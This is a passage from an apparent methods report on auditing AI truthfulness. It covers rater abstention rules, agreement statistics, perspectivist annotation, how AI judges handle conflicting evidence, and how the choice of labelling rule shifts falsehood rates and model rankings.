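Raters also need a rule for when a lack of evidence counts against a claim. Many fact-checkers call a claim false if they find nothing to support it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough evidence" instead, unless the claim was so unlikely that they had no real doubt it was false. "Shakira is Canadian" is refuted under this rule, because so much is known about her and none of it suggests she is Canadian. The claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since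 independence gets "not enough evidence", because records of an earlier one might never have been put online.

Niwa and colleagues chose a more lenient rule for claims that something did not happen, such as the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. Raters marked such a claim "supported" if none of the pages they had (at most ten) mentioned the event. The Kenyan claim might well have passed as true under that rule. The lack of a mention is good evidence only if the pages include the place where an announcement would have appeared.

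AVeriTeC has a fifth label, "Claim Too Vague", which annotators can use only at the last step of dispute resolution, after earlier annotators have reached different verdicts. It covers claims that are understandable but open to too many interpretations, such as the one about Ohio. This restriction prevents overuse of the label, but it misses vague claims that two annotators happened to read the same way. The published dataset contains only claims with the four main labels, so it leaves out those judged too vague. An auditor should report how many claims were judged too vague, so that a system can't escape checking through vague wording.

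AVeriTeC's annotators could also replace a vague claim with the more specific one that the journalists had investigated. For example, a claim that Amazon is hurting towns, cities and states might become a claim that they are losing tax revenue because of Amazon. This is reasonable when building a dataset, but an audit that did the same would attribute to the AI system a claim it never made.

### Agreement on the reason for abstaining

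When a second group of annotators rechecked 100 AVeriTeC claims, agreement on the four verdicts had a kappa of 0.62. This version of kappa assumes that raters choosing at random would use every label equally often. Fleiss' kappa, which uses the observed frequencies, was 0.50. *TSVer* (2025) applied the same four labels to 304 claims about statistics over time and found a kappa of 0.77 on the first measure. Raters may have less to interpret in numerical records than in news reports.

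Raters find it easier to agree that evidence is insufficient than to agree why. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two annotators examined 250 scientific claims with their candidate evidence. They agreed 94.8% of the time on whether "not enough information" was a valid label. On the 215 claims to which both gave that label, they chose the same type of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time (kappa 0.36). Merging the types into two broad groups raised agreement to 93%. These types are finer than the four reasons in the table above, but the result suggests that an auditor should offer raters few reasons for abstaining and trust the total share of abstentions more than its breakdown by reason.

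### When one verdict overrides two abstentions

Auditors who let raters abstain have to decide what to do when only some of them do. In JSFactCheckBench, one definite verdict is enough to override "not enough information", while "unevaluable", the label for claims that nobody could check even in principle, survives only if all three raters choose it. The rules have these effects:

| Verdicts of the three raters | Merged label |
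|---|---|
| Refuted, not enough information, not enough information | Refuted |
| Supported, supported, refuted | Supported |
| Refuted, unevaluable, unevaluable | Refuted |
| Not enough information, unevaluable, unevaluable | Not enough information |
| Unevaluable, unevaluable, unevaluable | Unevaluable |

The argument for the override is that a rater with a definite verdict has normally quoted a passage, while the other two may have missed it. Suppose one page settles a claim and each rater has a 60% chance of finding it. At least one of the three will find it 94% of the time, but a majority will only 65% of the time.

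The override also lets one rater's mistake decide the label. If no page settles the claim and each rater has a 3% chance of thinking one does, the merged label will be wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 0.3% under a majority rule. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and both matched the original labels on 94%. They worked from the passage behind the original judgement, so this tests whether people read a passage the same way, but not how often a rater missed a better passage.

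The "unevaluable" label also groups vague claims with opinions. One subtype covers claims that use words such as "many" or "sufficient" with no standard of comparison. For example, an auditor can't check the claim that Japan's government allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for international students, but could check it if it gave a figure, such as 22.2 billion yen. Other subtypes include value judgements and a system's remarks about itself, such as "I cannot provide detailed information about specific incidents or individuals". An auditor can safely exclude a system's remarks about itself, but excluding the scholarship claim rewards the system for leaving out the figure.

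### The falsehood rate as an interval

Of the 1,913 claims in JSFactCheckBench, 929 are supported, 250 refuted, 559 undecided for lack of information and 175 unevaluable. These counts give several falsehood rates:

| Treatment of the claims without a verdict | Calculation | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them in the denominator | 250 / 1,913 | 13.1% |
| Leave all of them out | 250 / 1,179 | 21.2% |
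| Leave out the unevaluable and count the undecided as true | 250 / 1,738 | 14.4% |
| Leave out the unevaluable and count the undecided as false | 809 / 1,738 | 46.5% |

The last two rows give the lowest and highest possible false-claim rates for the 1,738 evaluable claims. The rate is 14.4% if none of the 559 undecided claims is counted as false, as under the *NewsBench* rule. It rises to 46.5% if all of them are, as under a rule that rejects every claim that lacks support. Neither rate describes current AI systems, because the answers came from older models such as GPT-4 and responded to questions about misleading information on social media.

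The interval is wide because it makes no assumption about how many undecided claims are false. Its width equals the undecided share of the evaluable claims, 559 of 1,738, or 32 percentage points. A larger sample would not narrow it if the same share remained undecided. The interval is nearly as wide for claims that directly answer the user's question. Of these 460 evaluable claims, 70 were refuted and 140 were undecided, which gives a range from 15.2% to 45.7%.

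Using the single figure of 21.2% for all evaluable claims means assuming that undecided claims are false as often as decided ones. The actual share of false claims could be higher, because raters may find no evidence about a detail that an AI system invented, such as an athlete's time of birth. It could be lower if many undecided claims are accurate details that few websites mention. The interval doesn't require this assumption, but it does require that the other labels are correct and that every undecided claim is either true or false. A vague claim that the "unevaluable" rule failed to exclude might be neither.

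Better searches would narrow the interval. Only two claims had no candidate page, so raters usually had something to read but couldn't settle the claim from it. Niwa and colleagues ran one search query per claim, kept at most ten pages from approved websites, and excluded PDFs because long documents would have cost too much to check. Raters could not use paywalled pages or follow links. Some of the 559 claims may therefore be easy to settle with a government PDF.

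The auditor does not have to recheck all 559. Suppose that specialists investigate a random 100 of them thoroughly and find 24 false and 56 true, with 20 still undecided. Between 24% and 44% of the 100 are then false. If the same holds for all 559, the overall rate is between

(250 + 0.24 × 559) / 1,738 ≈ 22% and (250 + 0.44 × 559) / 1,738 ≈ 29%

The range shrinks from 32 points to about 6, plus sampling error of roughly three points at each end because the specialists checked only 100 claims. The sample has to be random, because if the specialists chose the claims that looked easiest to settle, the result would be weak evidence about the rest.

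### How raters and AI judges use the labels

How undecided claims are scored matters much less when there are few of them. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared automated methods for checking AI-written book summaries and answers about the news against their source texts. A claim is "inconclusive" if the source is ambiguous or contradictory and favours neither verdict, and "not fully supported" if the source never mentions it. At least one method returned "inconclusive" for 4% of the claims about books and 8% of those about news. The main scores excluded these claims, but counting them all as correct or all as incorrect made only a marginal difference.

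The final human labels for the book summaries contained no inconclusive claims. For the news answers, annotators had a separate column to mark when they were unsure. This is useful because an annotator's doubt about their own judgement is different from a finding that the sources conflict.

Conflict labels may be rare because sources seldom conflict or because raters avoid the labels. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested whether AI judges use the label when they should. The test used 150 claims from AVeriTeC's conflicting class, with the evidence human annotators had collected. The instructions strongly favoured the label. They listed four conditions for choosing it, told the judge not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three examples, all with "conflicting" as the answer.

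The judges still answered "supported" or "refuted" on many of the 150 claims:

| Judge | Gave a true-or-false verdict |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% |

With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels, the figures rose to between 59% and 64%. The judges were also too definite when evidence was missing, giving a true-or-false verdict on 8.6% to 28.6% of the 35 claims labelled "not enough evidence". Searching for more evidence might fix those cases, but it wouldn't help with the conflicting claims, where the judge already had evidence for both sides.

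The judges often seem to have recognised the conflict. In a separate conversation, Xu asked each one whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a definite verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The question was unreliable for the other two judges, which often failed to report a conflict even where their own verdict had been "conflicting". Because the question drew attention to both sides, the answers don't show that the judges considered both while reaching their original verdicts.

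Asking a judge to list the evidence on each side before its verdict helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a definite verdict on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also mislabeled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. Much of the apparent improvement came from using the "conflicting" label more often, whether or not it fitted.

Majority voting among judges can hide an abstention. Xu also tested a panel of three older models, which gave a definite verdict on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. Among those cases with a complete set of votes, nearly half had one judge who abstained and was outvoted by the other two. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" block a definite verdict reduced the 18.7% to 10%, but also lowered the panel's accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%. JSFactCheckBench uses almost the reverse rule, in which a single definite verdict overrides two abstentions.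 The choice between the rules depends on whether raters are more likely to overlook evidence or to overlook a conflict.

These error rates assume that AVeriTeC's conflicting labels are correct, but nobody has established how reliable that class is. The overall kappa of 0.62 is weak evidence of its reliability, because a typical set of 100 claims includes only six or seven conflicting ones. Xu had two people review whether the conflict should stand for 20 claims, and both thought it should not for 15 of them. Of the other five, one reviewer found a genuine conflict in three and the other reviewer found one in the remaining two. In a further reading, one person found that 9 of the 20 claims had no definite truth condition, usually because they gave no time period or used a word such as "unfair" without a standard.

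Twenty claims are too few to estimate an error rate, but they make it harder to say that a judge was wrong. A panel of models rated the claim about masks and hypoxia as refuted, with 96% confidence. This verdict is wrong according to the dataset's label, but a careful person who took the claim to be about people in general might have given the same one.

AI judges can also abstain too readily. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines 33 cases in which an automated checker answered "not enough evidence" although it had the complete reference evidence. In some, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The reference label was "refuted", but the checker abstained because the passages did not cover the event itself. Auditors need to decide in their guidelines whether a satirical origin is enough to refute a story, since a better search would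 not settle this.

### Whether abstention lets raters avoid hard work

One objection to abstention categories is that they let raters skip the search for evidence. Raters have to quote a passage to choose "supported", but not to choose "not enough information". In JSFactCheckBench, a judgement took three minutes on average, although an honest abstention meant going through up to ten web pages. The label wouldn't show whether a rater had read all ten or given up after skimming two.

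Abstention can also be the right answer after a lot of work. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each checked the same five medical claims against research abstracts. In 20 of the 25 judgements, they found no relevant abstracts. Agreement stayed low even after several rounds of feedback to improve the task. Five claims are a small sample, but forcing these experts to choose "true" or "false" would have produced verdicts without evidence.

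Without an abstention label, a lazy rater can still avoid work by guessing, and the guess will look like any other verdict. Abstentions are visible, so the auditor can publish the share of unresolved claims and have a second rater recheck a sample. If the second rater quickly settles half of them, the first was not searching properly. The auditor can also hide claims with known answers among the rest and compare how often each rater abstains on them.

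AVeriTeC's guidelines make abstaining more demanding. Annotators who choose "not enough evidence" at the checking stage must write down what information is missing, and those who report a conflict must say which answers contradict each other. A written reason also gives the next rater a place to start. During dispute resolution, annotators must try to find more evidence before settling on "not enough evidence".

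These checks work only if the auditor reports unresolved claims prominently. If the headline figure includes only decided claims, as the 21.2% figure does, a developer benefits whenever raters give up on a false claim, because that claim drops out of the calculation. If the auditor publishes the interval instead, every unnecessary abstention widens it, and readers can see how much of the work is unfinished.

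## Rater disagreement treated as data

An abstention category still gives each claim one label, even if half the raters would have called it true and half false. An auditor can instead keep every rater's verdict and publish the split, which is called perspectivist annotation. Researchers developed this method mainly for questions such as whether a comment is offensive, where people's reactions are part of what the researchers want to measure. It is harder to justify for factual claims, because people's reactions don't make a claim true.

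### From "crowd truth" to human label variation

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, disputed the assumption that every example has one correct label. They asked online workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, used in medical scans, to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some workers thought it described a cause and others a side effect, and either reading is reasonable. But they all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Because unclear sentences produced more disagreement, Aroyo and Welty treated the disagreement as information about the sentence, and called the full record of answers "crowd truth".

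They also objected to detailed guidelines. In their experience, such guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because annotators had to make choices they might not believe in. A cut-off for the word "most" could have the same effect in an audit.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the more neutral term "human label variation" for plausible variation in labels, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. The paper draws on Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that some splits persist however many people vote.

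The term "perspectivism" comes from work that includes Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Under weak perspectivism, researchers collect many labels and then merge them, while under strong perspectivism they keep all the labels when they train and test a model. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiology experts diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. The dissenting diagnoses may have been legitimate opinions or individual mistakes.

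In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 120 works and find that researchers have moved from predicting one agreed label towards predicting how individuals or groups would answer, and in a few cases the full distribution of answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They argue that researchers first saw variation as noise and then as a useful signal, and should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German).

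### Keeping every verdict and denying that one is correct

The modest position in this literature is that auditors should keep and publish every rater's verdict, since readers can calculate the majority from these but cannot recover them from the majority. Someone can accept this and still believe that each audited claim has exactly one correct verdict. Cabitza and colleagues' "strong perspectivism" is modest in this sense, because it concerns what researchers do with labels.

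A stronger claim is that there may be no single correct verdict. This is plausible for some statements, such as "he is tall" said of a man who is 179 cm tall. Aroyo and Welty apply the claim to nearly everything. They call truth "entirely relative" in every field except mathematics, and think it depends mostly on what people agree about. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) likewise write, in a review of data-labelling research, that the idea of a single "ground truth" rests on a "positivistic fallacy" that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

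Aroyo and Welty's experiments don't support such a broad conclusion, because their workers judged what a sentence expressed, not whether it was true. One sentence said that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, haemophilic arthropathy. Medical experts marked it as stating that haemophilia causes the joint disease, because they knew that it does. Online workers read the sentence more literally and correctly did not mark it that way. Overall accuracy was similar, at 81% for the workers and 79% for the experts, but this doesn't justify letting untrained workers decide medical facts.

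Other perspectivists make narrower claims. Plank accepts that a single ground truth makes sense for a question such as "What is the capital of Italy?". Xu and colleagues are concerned with preference data, in which people choose the best of several AI answers and may weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently. People can disagree about how short an answer should be without any of them being mistaken, which is not true of a disagreement about Italy's capital.

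A pattern in who disagrees doesn't establish the stronger claim either. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on political science, classes disagreement as irreducible when it follows annotators' identity, such as their party, race or gender. That may be right for judgements of offensiveness, but official figures can settle whether unemployment rose last year, even if raters divide neatly by party.

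### Measuring a verdict distribution

A verdict distribution lists the share of raters who gave each verdict. Suppose ten raters judge three claims from earlier sections, and the auditor scores "true" as 0, "half true" as 1 and "false" as 2. The verdicts here are invented:

| Claim | True | Half true | False | Average | Entropy | Opposition Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott cut education to pay for tax breaks | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
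| Lawson was first established in 1975 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most states say the Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.36 |

The average is 1, or "half true", for all three claims, so it hides the two opposed camps on the claim about Lawson.

Entropy measures how spread out the verdicts are. If *p* is the share of raters who chose a label, then

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

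with the sum taken over all labels that somebody chose. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when raters split evenly between two labels. Entropy separates the claim about Scott from the other two, but it ignores the order of the labels. An even split between "true" and "half true" has the same entropy as one between "true" and "false". The claim about the Security Council has the highest entropy, although fewer raters flatly contradict each other about it than about Lawson.

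Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, designed the Opposition Index to detect opposed camps. They divide a scale into low, middle and high ratings and calculate

index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

where each word stands for the share of raters in that part of the scale. The index is 1 if half the raters are at each end, and 0 if one end is empty. For the Security Council claim it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36.

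Variance, a common measure of spread, can miss this difference. Suppose ten raters use a five-level scale from 0 for "true" to 4 for "false". If five choose "true" and five choose "half true", the variance is 1. It is also 1 if five choose "mostly true" and five choose "mostly false". But the Opposition Index is 0 in the first case, where nobody rates the claim "mostly false" or "false", and 1 in the second.

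The index needs a scale with a middle option, because with only "true" and "false" it is just twice the minority's share. It is also sensitive to a single careless rater on a small panel. If four raters choose "true" and one chooses "false" by mistake, the index is 0.4, higher than for the Security Council claim. Zhang and Çöltekin tested it on ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language, and two of their three datasets averaged only four or five ratings per item. Their models often underestimated how opposed people's ratings were. Nobody has yet shown how well the index works on factual claims.

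### Predicting the split and predicting each rater

If an AI system could predict how raters would divide over a claim, an auditor could find likely disputes without paying a large panel. Researchers compare such a prediction with the actual split by measuring the distance between them. Manhattan distance adds up the differences for each label. If a model predicts 40% "true", 20% "half true" and 40% "false" for the claim about Lawson, the distance from the actual split is

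|0.4 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0| + |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.4

Under Manhattan distance, a perfect prediction scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 2. Like entropy, Manhattan distance does not depend on the order of the labels. If all ten raters choose "false", a prediction that all will choose "half true" scores 2, as does a prediction that all will choose "true". Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted verdicts would have to move along the scale to match the raters' verdicts, which is one step from "half true" and two from "true".

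A model can also predict each rater's answer. If it predicts "true" for the five raters who called the claim about Lawson false, and "false" for the five who called it true, it matches the split exactly, with a Manhattan distance of 0, but is wrong about every rater.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a research competition that tested both kinds of prediction. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. In the paraphrase data, four raters compared "Have you seen an alien craft?" with "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5 and gave scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4.

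The three best systems predicted individual raters first and derived the split from those predictions. The results depended heavily on how much the systems could learn about each rater. The irony data had 506 raters, and the winning system mispredicted 28.9% of their verdicts, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. The paraphrase data had only four raters, who each rated all 500 pairs and explained their ratings. The best system's predictions for that data were off by an average of 8% of the scale's length, compared with 36% for guessing the most common rating.

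These results are weak evidence of how well a system could predict disagreement in a truthfulness audit, because none of the datasets contained factual claims to check and all the raters in the test had also appeared in the training data. An auditor with a perfect prediction would still learn only what raters will say. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, warn that a model tailored to individual users could support misinformation that a user already believes.

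### The objection that truth is not a vote

Suppose seven of ten raters accept a wrong date because a popular website gives it. The claim is not 70% true, and it need not have a 70% chance of being true, since seven people who rely on one website supply only one piece of evidence. This rules out using the distribution of verdicts to measure how true a claim is.

A perspectivist can reply that the distribution describes judgements and not facts. It is a fact that seven of ten raters accepted the date, even though the date is wrong. This answers the objection, but it also means that an auditor can't simply average the shares of "false" verdicts and call the result a falsehood rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are false and that each rater independently gives the wrong verdict 3% of the time. The average share of "false" verdicts is then

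(20 × 0.97 + 980 × 0.03) / 1,000 ≈ 4.9%

although only 2% of the claims are false. Because most claims are true, most of the "false" verdicts are mistakes. A majority vote among five such raters would give almost exactly 2%, since three of them would rarely slip on the same claim. For claims that have a clear answer, merging the verdicts is therefore better than averaging them.

An audit may still use the distribution when it needs to measure the judgements themselves, as it does for a claim whose wording people understand in different ways. For example, a panel of ordinary users could show how many listeners take "biggest" to mean "highest", which Evans and colleagues would need to know to score the claim about Mount Everest. For a contested claim, the auditor needs to know whether qualified experts are divided. The distribution of the experts' verdicts is direct evidence of that, but a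 split among online workers is not.

For other claims, the distribution of ratings shows the auditor what to recheck. If five raters say a company was founded in 1975 and five say it wasn't, someone should look up the date. The auditor can then give a verdict and publish the split beside it. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that must issue one binding ruling but records the dissenting opinions.

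### Choosing the raters

Fleisig and colleagues point out that perspectivist researchers often don't say whether their question has a correct answer, or whose views should count. They describe a range from "democratic" labelling, where everyone's opinion has equal weight, to "expert-driven" labelling. All members of a community should have a say in its norms, but it would be unreasonable to have people without medical training label medical data. An audit may need both kinds of labelling, because physicians can judge whether a treatment works but have no special authority on what ordinary readers understand by "most".

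The instructions can also affect how raters split. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned. Raters may likewise hesitate to call a claim "false" if they know the verdict counts against a named company.

With few raters, the distribution is mostly noise. If a large population is evenly divided about a claim, a random panel of five will still split 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases, which looks like a clear majority. Cabitza and colleagues recommend at least 12 raters for a question with two answers. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers settled at about 15 workers per sentence, but expected this number to vary by subject. Even with 15 raters, the standard error of an even split is 13 percentage points. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on three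 annotators. At the same rate, 15 annotators would cost about $37.50 per claim, or $37,500 for 1,000 claims.

Adding raters doesn't stop each one from having lapses or getting confused. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. They acknowledge that observed disagreement may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as real differences of perspective.

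An expert minority can also be right. Suppose nine raters accept that "Lawson was first established in 1975", and one rejects it because she knows about the American dairy store of 1939. The 9–1 split looks the same as a split caused by one careless rater, and some quality-control methods would remove her. Aroyo and Welty label workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker, which could also describe the only specialist on a panel. They set aside the least clear sentences first, but this would not exclude a precise claim about an obscure subject.

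Cabitza and colleagues suggest weighting raters by accuracy, which they allow auditors to measure either on claims with known answers or by agreement with the majority. The first measure helps, but the second gives even less weight to a lone specialist who is right. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking whether raters give the same answer when asked again, and a lone specialist usually would. The auditor should also read the evidence behind minority verdicts, since one rater's source from 1939 can be better evidence than nine other raters' votes.

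### Graded answers about COVID-19

In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) apply perspectivism to factual answers. They used 6,323 answers from 299 people in Ecuador and Peru to questions about COVID-19, such as how the disease spreads and whether masks are reusable. Four trained students compared the answers with official health guidance and scored them from 0 to 1, with partial credit for incomplete answers. They gave 17,305 scores, about 2.7 per answer. On the seven questions used in the main analysis, agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.42 to 0.70. Raters can therefore disagree noticeably about how much credit a partly correct answer deserves, even with a reference answer.

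Kellert and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the difficulty of the questions. Differences between questions accounted for 33.7% of the variance in scores, and differences between raters for 1.1%. But as in the HealthBench analysis, these figures describe variance in the scores, not in how much raters disagreed about an answer. The small share for raters shows only that no rater was much stricter than the others overall.

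The researchers also compared groups of respondents at different levels of rater agreement. City residents scored higher than rural residents overall, averaging 0.70 to their 0.64. The city residents' lead was larger on questions where raters agreed strongly. Rural residents did better on questions with medium agreement, and the groups did not differ where agreement was low. Kellert and colleagues conclude that valid analysis requires keeping the disagreement in the data.

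This conclusion is too strong, because the questions differ between levels of agreement. Rural residents may simply have known more about the topics in the middle group. The statistical evidence for the reversal was also not very strong (p = 0.035), and the researchers made many such comparisons. Still, an auditor can borrow the method. If one AI system beats another only on claims that raters disagree about, its lead may depend on how the raters treat doubtful claims. Readers can check this only if the auditor publishes the individual verdicts.

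### False claims that every judge accepts

Agreement can be misleading too, particularly among AI judges. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and made false ones by changing a number or a name. Three small language models from different companies then judged each claim without any sources. To exclude claims that were too hard, Zhou and Lin counted only false claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had correctly rejected:

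| Change to the claim | False claims counted | All three judges accepted | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 214 | 15.9% | about 5% |
| A name | 286 | 3.1% | about 0.2% |

The judges tended to miss the same falsehoods, so three votes gave much less evidence than three independent checks would have. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Of 190 false scientific claims from SciFact, a panel of larger models unanimously accepted 21, while the small models had accepted 10.

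Sources helped much more than extra votes. When the small models received trusted reference texts, they no longer unanimously accepted any of the false claims in these three sets. This is a best case, because the references were reliable and relevant. In another test on SciFact, Zhou and Lin rechecked the claims that a majority had accepted, using up to three sentences from a simple keyword search. The share of false claims accepted fell from 21% to 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from about 60% to 33%, because the search often failed to find support for them.

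The percentages don't carry over to judges such as the one in *NewsBench*, which was built on stronger models and could search the web. Such judges can still share errors if they rely on the same misleading page. A panel of models is also a poor substitute for a varied human panel. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites studies in which the splits produced by AI annotators only partly matched human disagreement.

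When three judges accept the same false claim, the entropy and the Opposition Index are both zero. An auditor who rechecks only disputed claims will miss these errors, and should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts against sources. The sample has to be fairly large. If a careful check of 200 unanimously accepted claims finds no falsehoods, up to about 1.5% of all such claims could still be false at the 95% confidence level, which is more than the 0.85% false-claim rate that *NewsBench* reported for ChatGPT.

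## How the labelling rule changes an audit's result

Suppose an AI system, System A, makes 1,000 claims. Raters agree that 900 are true and 40 are false. The other 60 are disputed, and on each of these 30% of raters would say "false" and 70% "true". If the raters make no mistakes, the falsehood rate depends only on how the auditor handles the 60 disputed claims:

| Rule | Calculation | Falsehood rate |
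|---|---|---|
| Forced verdict, doubt counts as true | 40 / 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Abstention, rate among decided claims | 40 / 940 | 4.3% |
| Forced verdict, majority of three raters | (40 + 0.216 × 60) / 1,000 | 5.3% |
| Verdict distribution, average share of "false" votes | (40 + 0.3 × 60) / 1,000 | 5.8% |
| Graded scale, disputed claims count as half false | (40 + 0.5 × 60) / 1,000 | 7.0% |
| Forced verdict, doubt counts as false | 100 / 1,000 | 10.0% |

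If a buyer accepts only systems with a falsehood rate of 5% or less, System A passes under the top two rules and fails under the other four.

All the rules fit one formula:

rate = (false claims + *w* × disputed claims) / all claims

Here *w* is how much each disputed claim adds to the count of false claims. It is 0 if disputed claims count as true and 1 if they count as false. Leaving them out has the same effect as setting *w* to the falsehood rate among the decided claims, about 0.04.

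Under majority voting, *w* depends on the size of the panel. If 30% of raters would call a claim "false", a majority of a three-person panel will do so 21.6% of the time, but a majority of a five-person panel only 16.3% of the time. With five raters per claim, System A's expected rate drops to 4.98%, just within the limit.

### Sampling error and label uncertainty

If 6% of claims stay disputed however many the auditor checks, a larger sample narrows only the sampling error:

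| Claims checked | Sampling error at a 4% rate | Range from the choice of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.2 points | 4.0% to 10.0% |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | 4.0% to 10.0% |
| 100,000 | ±0.1 points | 4.0% to 10.0% |

If doubtful claims count as true, a sample of about 1,500 claims is enough to show that a 4% rate of false claims is below the 5% limit. Sampling more claims cannot show whether the limit should apply to that rate or to the 10% rate that results from counting doubtful claims as false.

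An interval that allows for both kinds of uncertainty runs from 2.8% to 11.9% with 1,000 claims and from 3.6% to 10.6% with 10,000. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, the extra 9,000 claims would cost $67,500 and narrow the interval by about two points. Settling half of the original 60 disputed claims would narrow it by about three points, so an auditor with extra money should usually spend it on the disputed claims first.

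### A system with fewer false claims and more disputed ones

System B also makes 1,000 claims, of which 780 are clearly true, 20 are clearly false and 200 are disputed. Raters again split 30–70 on each disputed claim.

| Rule | System A | System B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt counts as true | 4.0% | 2.0% | B |
| Decided claims only | 4.3% | 2.5% | B |
| Majority of three | 5.3% | 6.3% | A |
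| Average vote | 5.8% | 8.0% | A |
| Disputed claims count as half false | 7.0% | 12.0% | A |
| Doubt counts as false | 10.0% | 22.0% | A |

If every disputed claim has the same weight *w* in both systems, B has the lower rate only when *w* is below 1/7, the value at which 40 + 60*w* equals 20 + 200*w*. Changing only the number of raters can change which system has the lower rate. With seven raters per claim, a majority says "false" on 12.6% of disputed claims, slightly less than 1/7, so B now has the lower rate, at 4.5% against 4.8%.

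### Real benchmarks under different rules

Researchers have scored some real benchmarks under several rules. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, studied summaries by ten AI models. Human annotators marked statements that the source text did not support. They called a statement "benign" if it was true or reasonable anyway, "questionable" if people might differ on whether it was an error, and "unwanted" if it was a clear error. Each summary received the worst label of any statement in it. These are the results for four of the models, with their ranks among the ten:

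| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% (5th) | 59.0% (4th) | 65.6% (2nd) |

The published percentages are consistent with 61 summaries per model, so GPT-3.5 Turbo leads the last column by only two summaries. The reversal between Claude and Gemini is larger. Claude did slightly better than Gemini when only clear errors counted, but 18 points worse when everything flagged counted, largely because Claude often added true information that was not in the source.

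A truthfulness audit would not count true additions as false, so the middle column comes closest to an audit that counts doubtful claims as false. Including questionable cases raised the ten models' rates by 5 to 16 points but changed their order only slightly. All these rates are far higher than in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

Doubtful cases can also outnumber clear errors in newer models' output. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from AI summaries. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful to the source. Across all the models, an average of about 9% could be verified only with outside knowledge. One summary, for example, said the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters, while the article mentioned only the green jacket that winners receive. An auditor who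 is allowed to search the web can settle most such cases, so the share of disputed claims in a truthfulness audit could be lower.

The wording of a rule matters even more when an AI judge applies it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected answers from three small models to the same 300 questions. A human annotator checked whether each answer contained anything false. AI judges then labelled the answers under two instructions. One told them to flag anything that a short reference answer did not support, and the other told them to flag only contradictions and false details. The published error counts imply these rates of flagged answers:

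| Model that answered | Human | GPT-5.4, unsupported | Claude Opus 4.7, unsupported | GPT-5.4, false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 79.3% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 81.0% | 48.3% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 99.0% | 54.3% | 58.7% |

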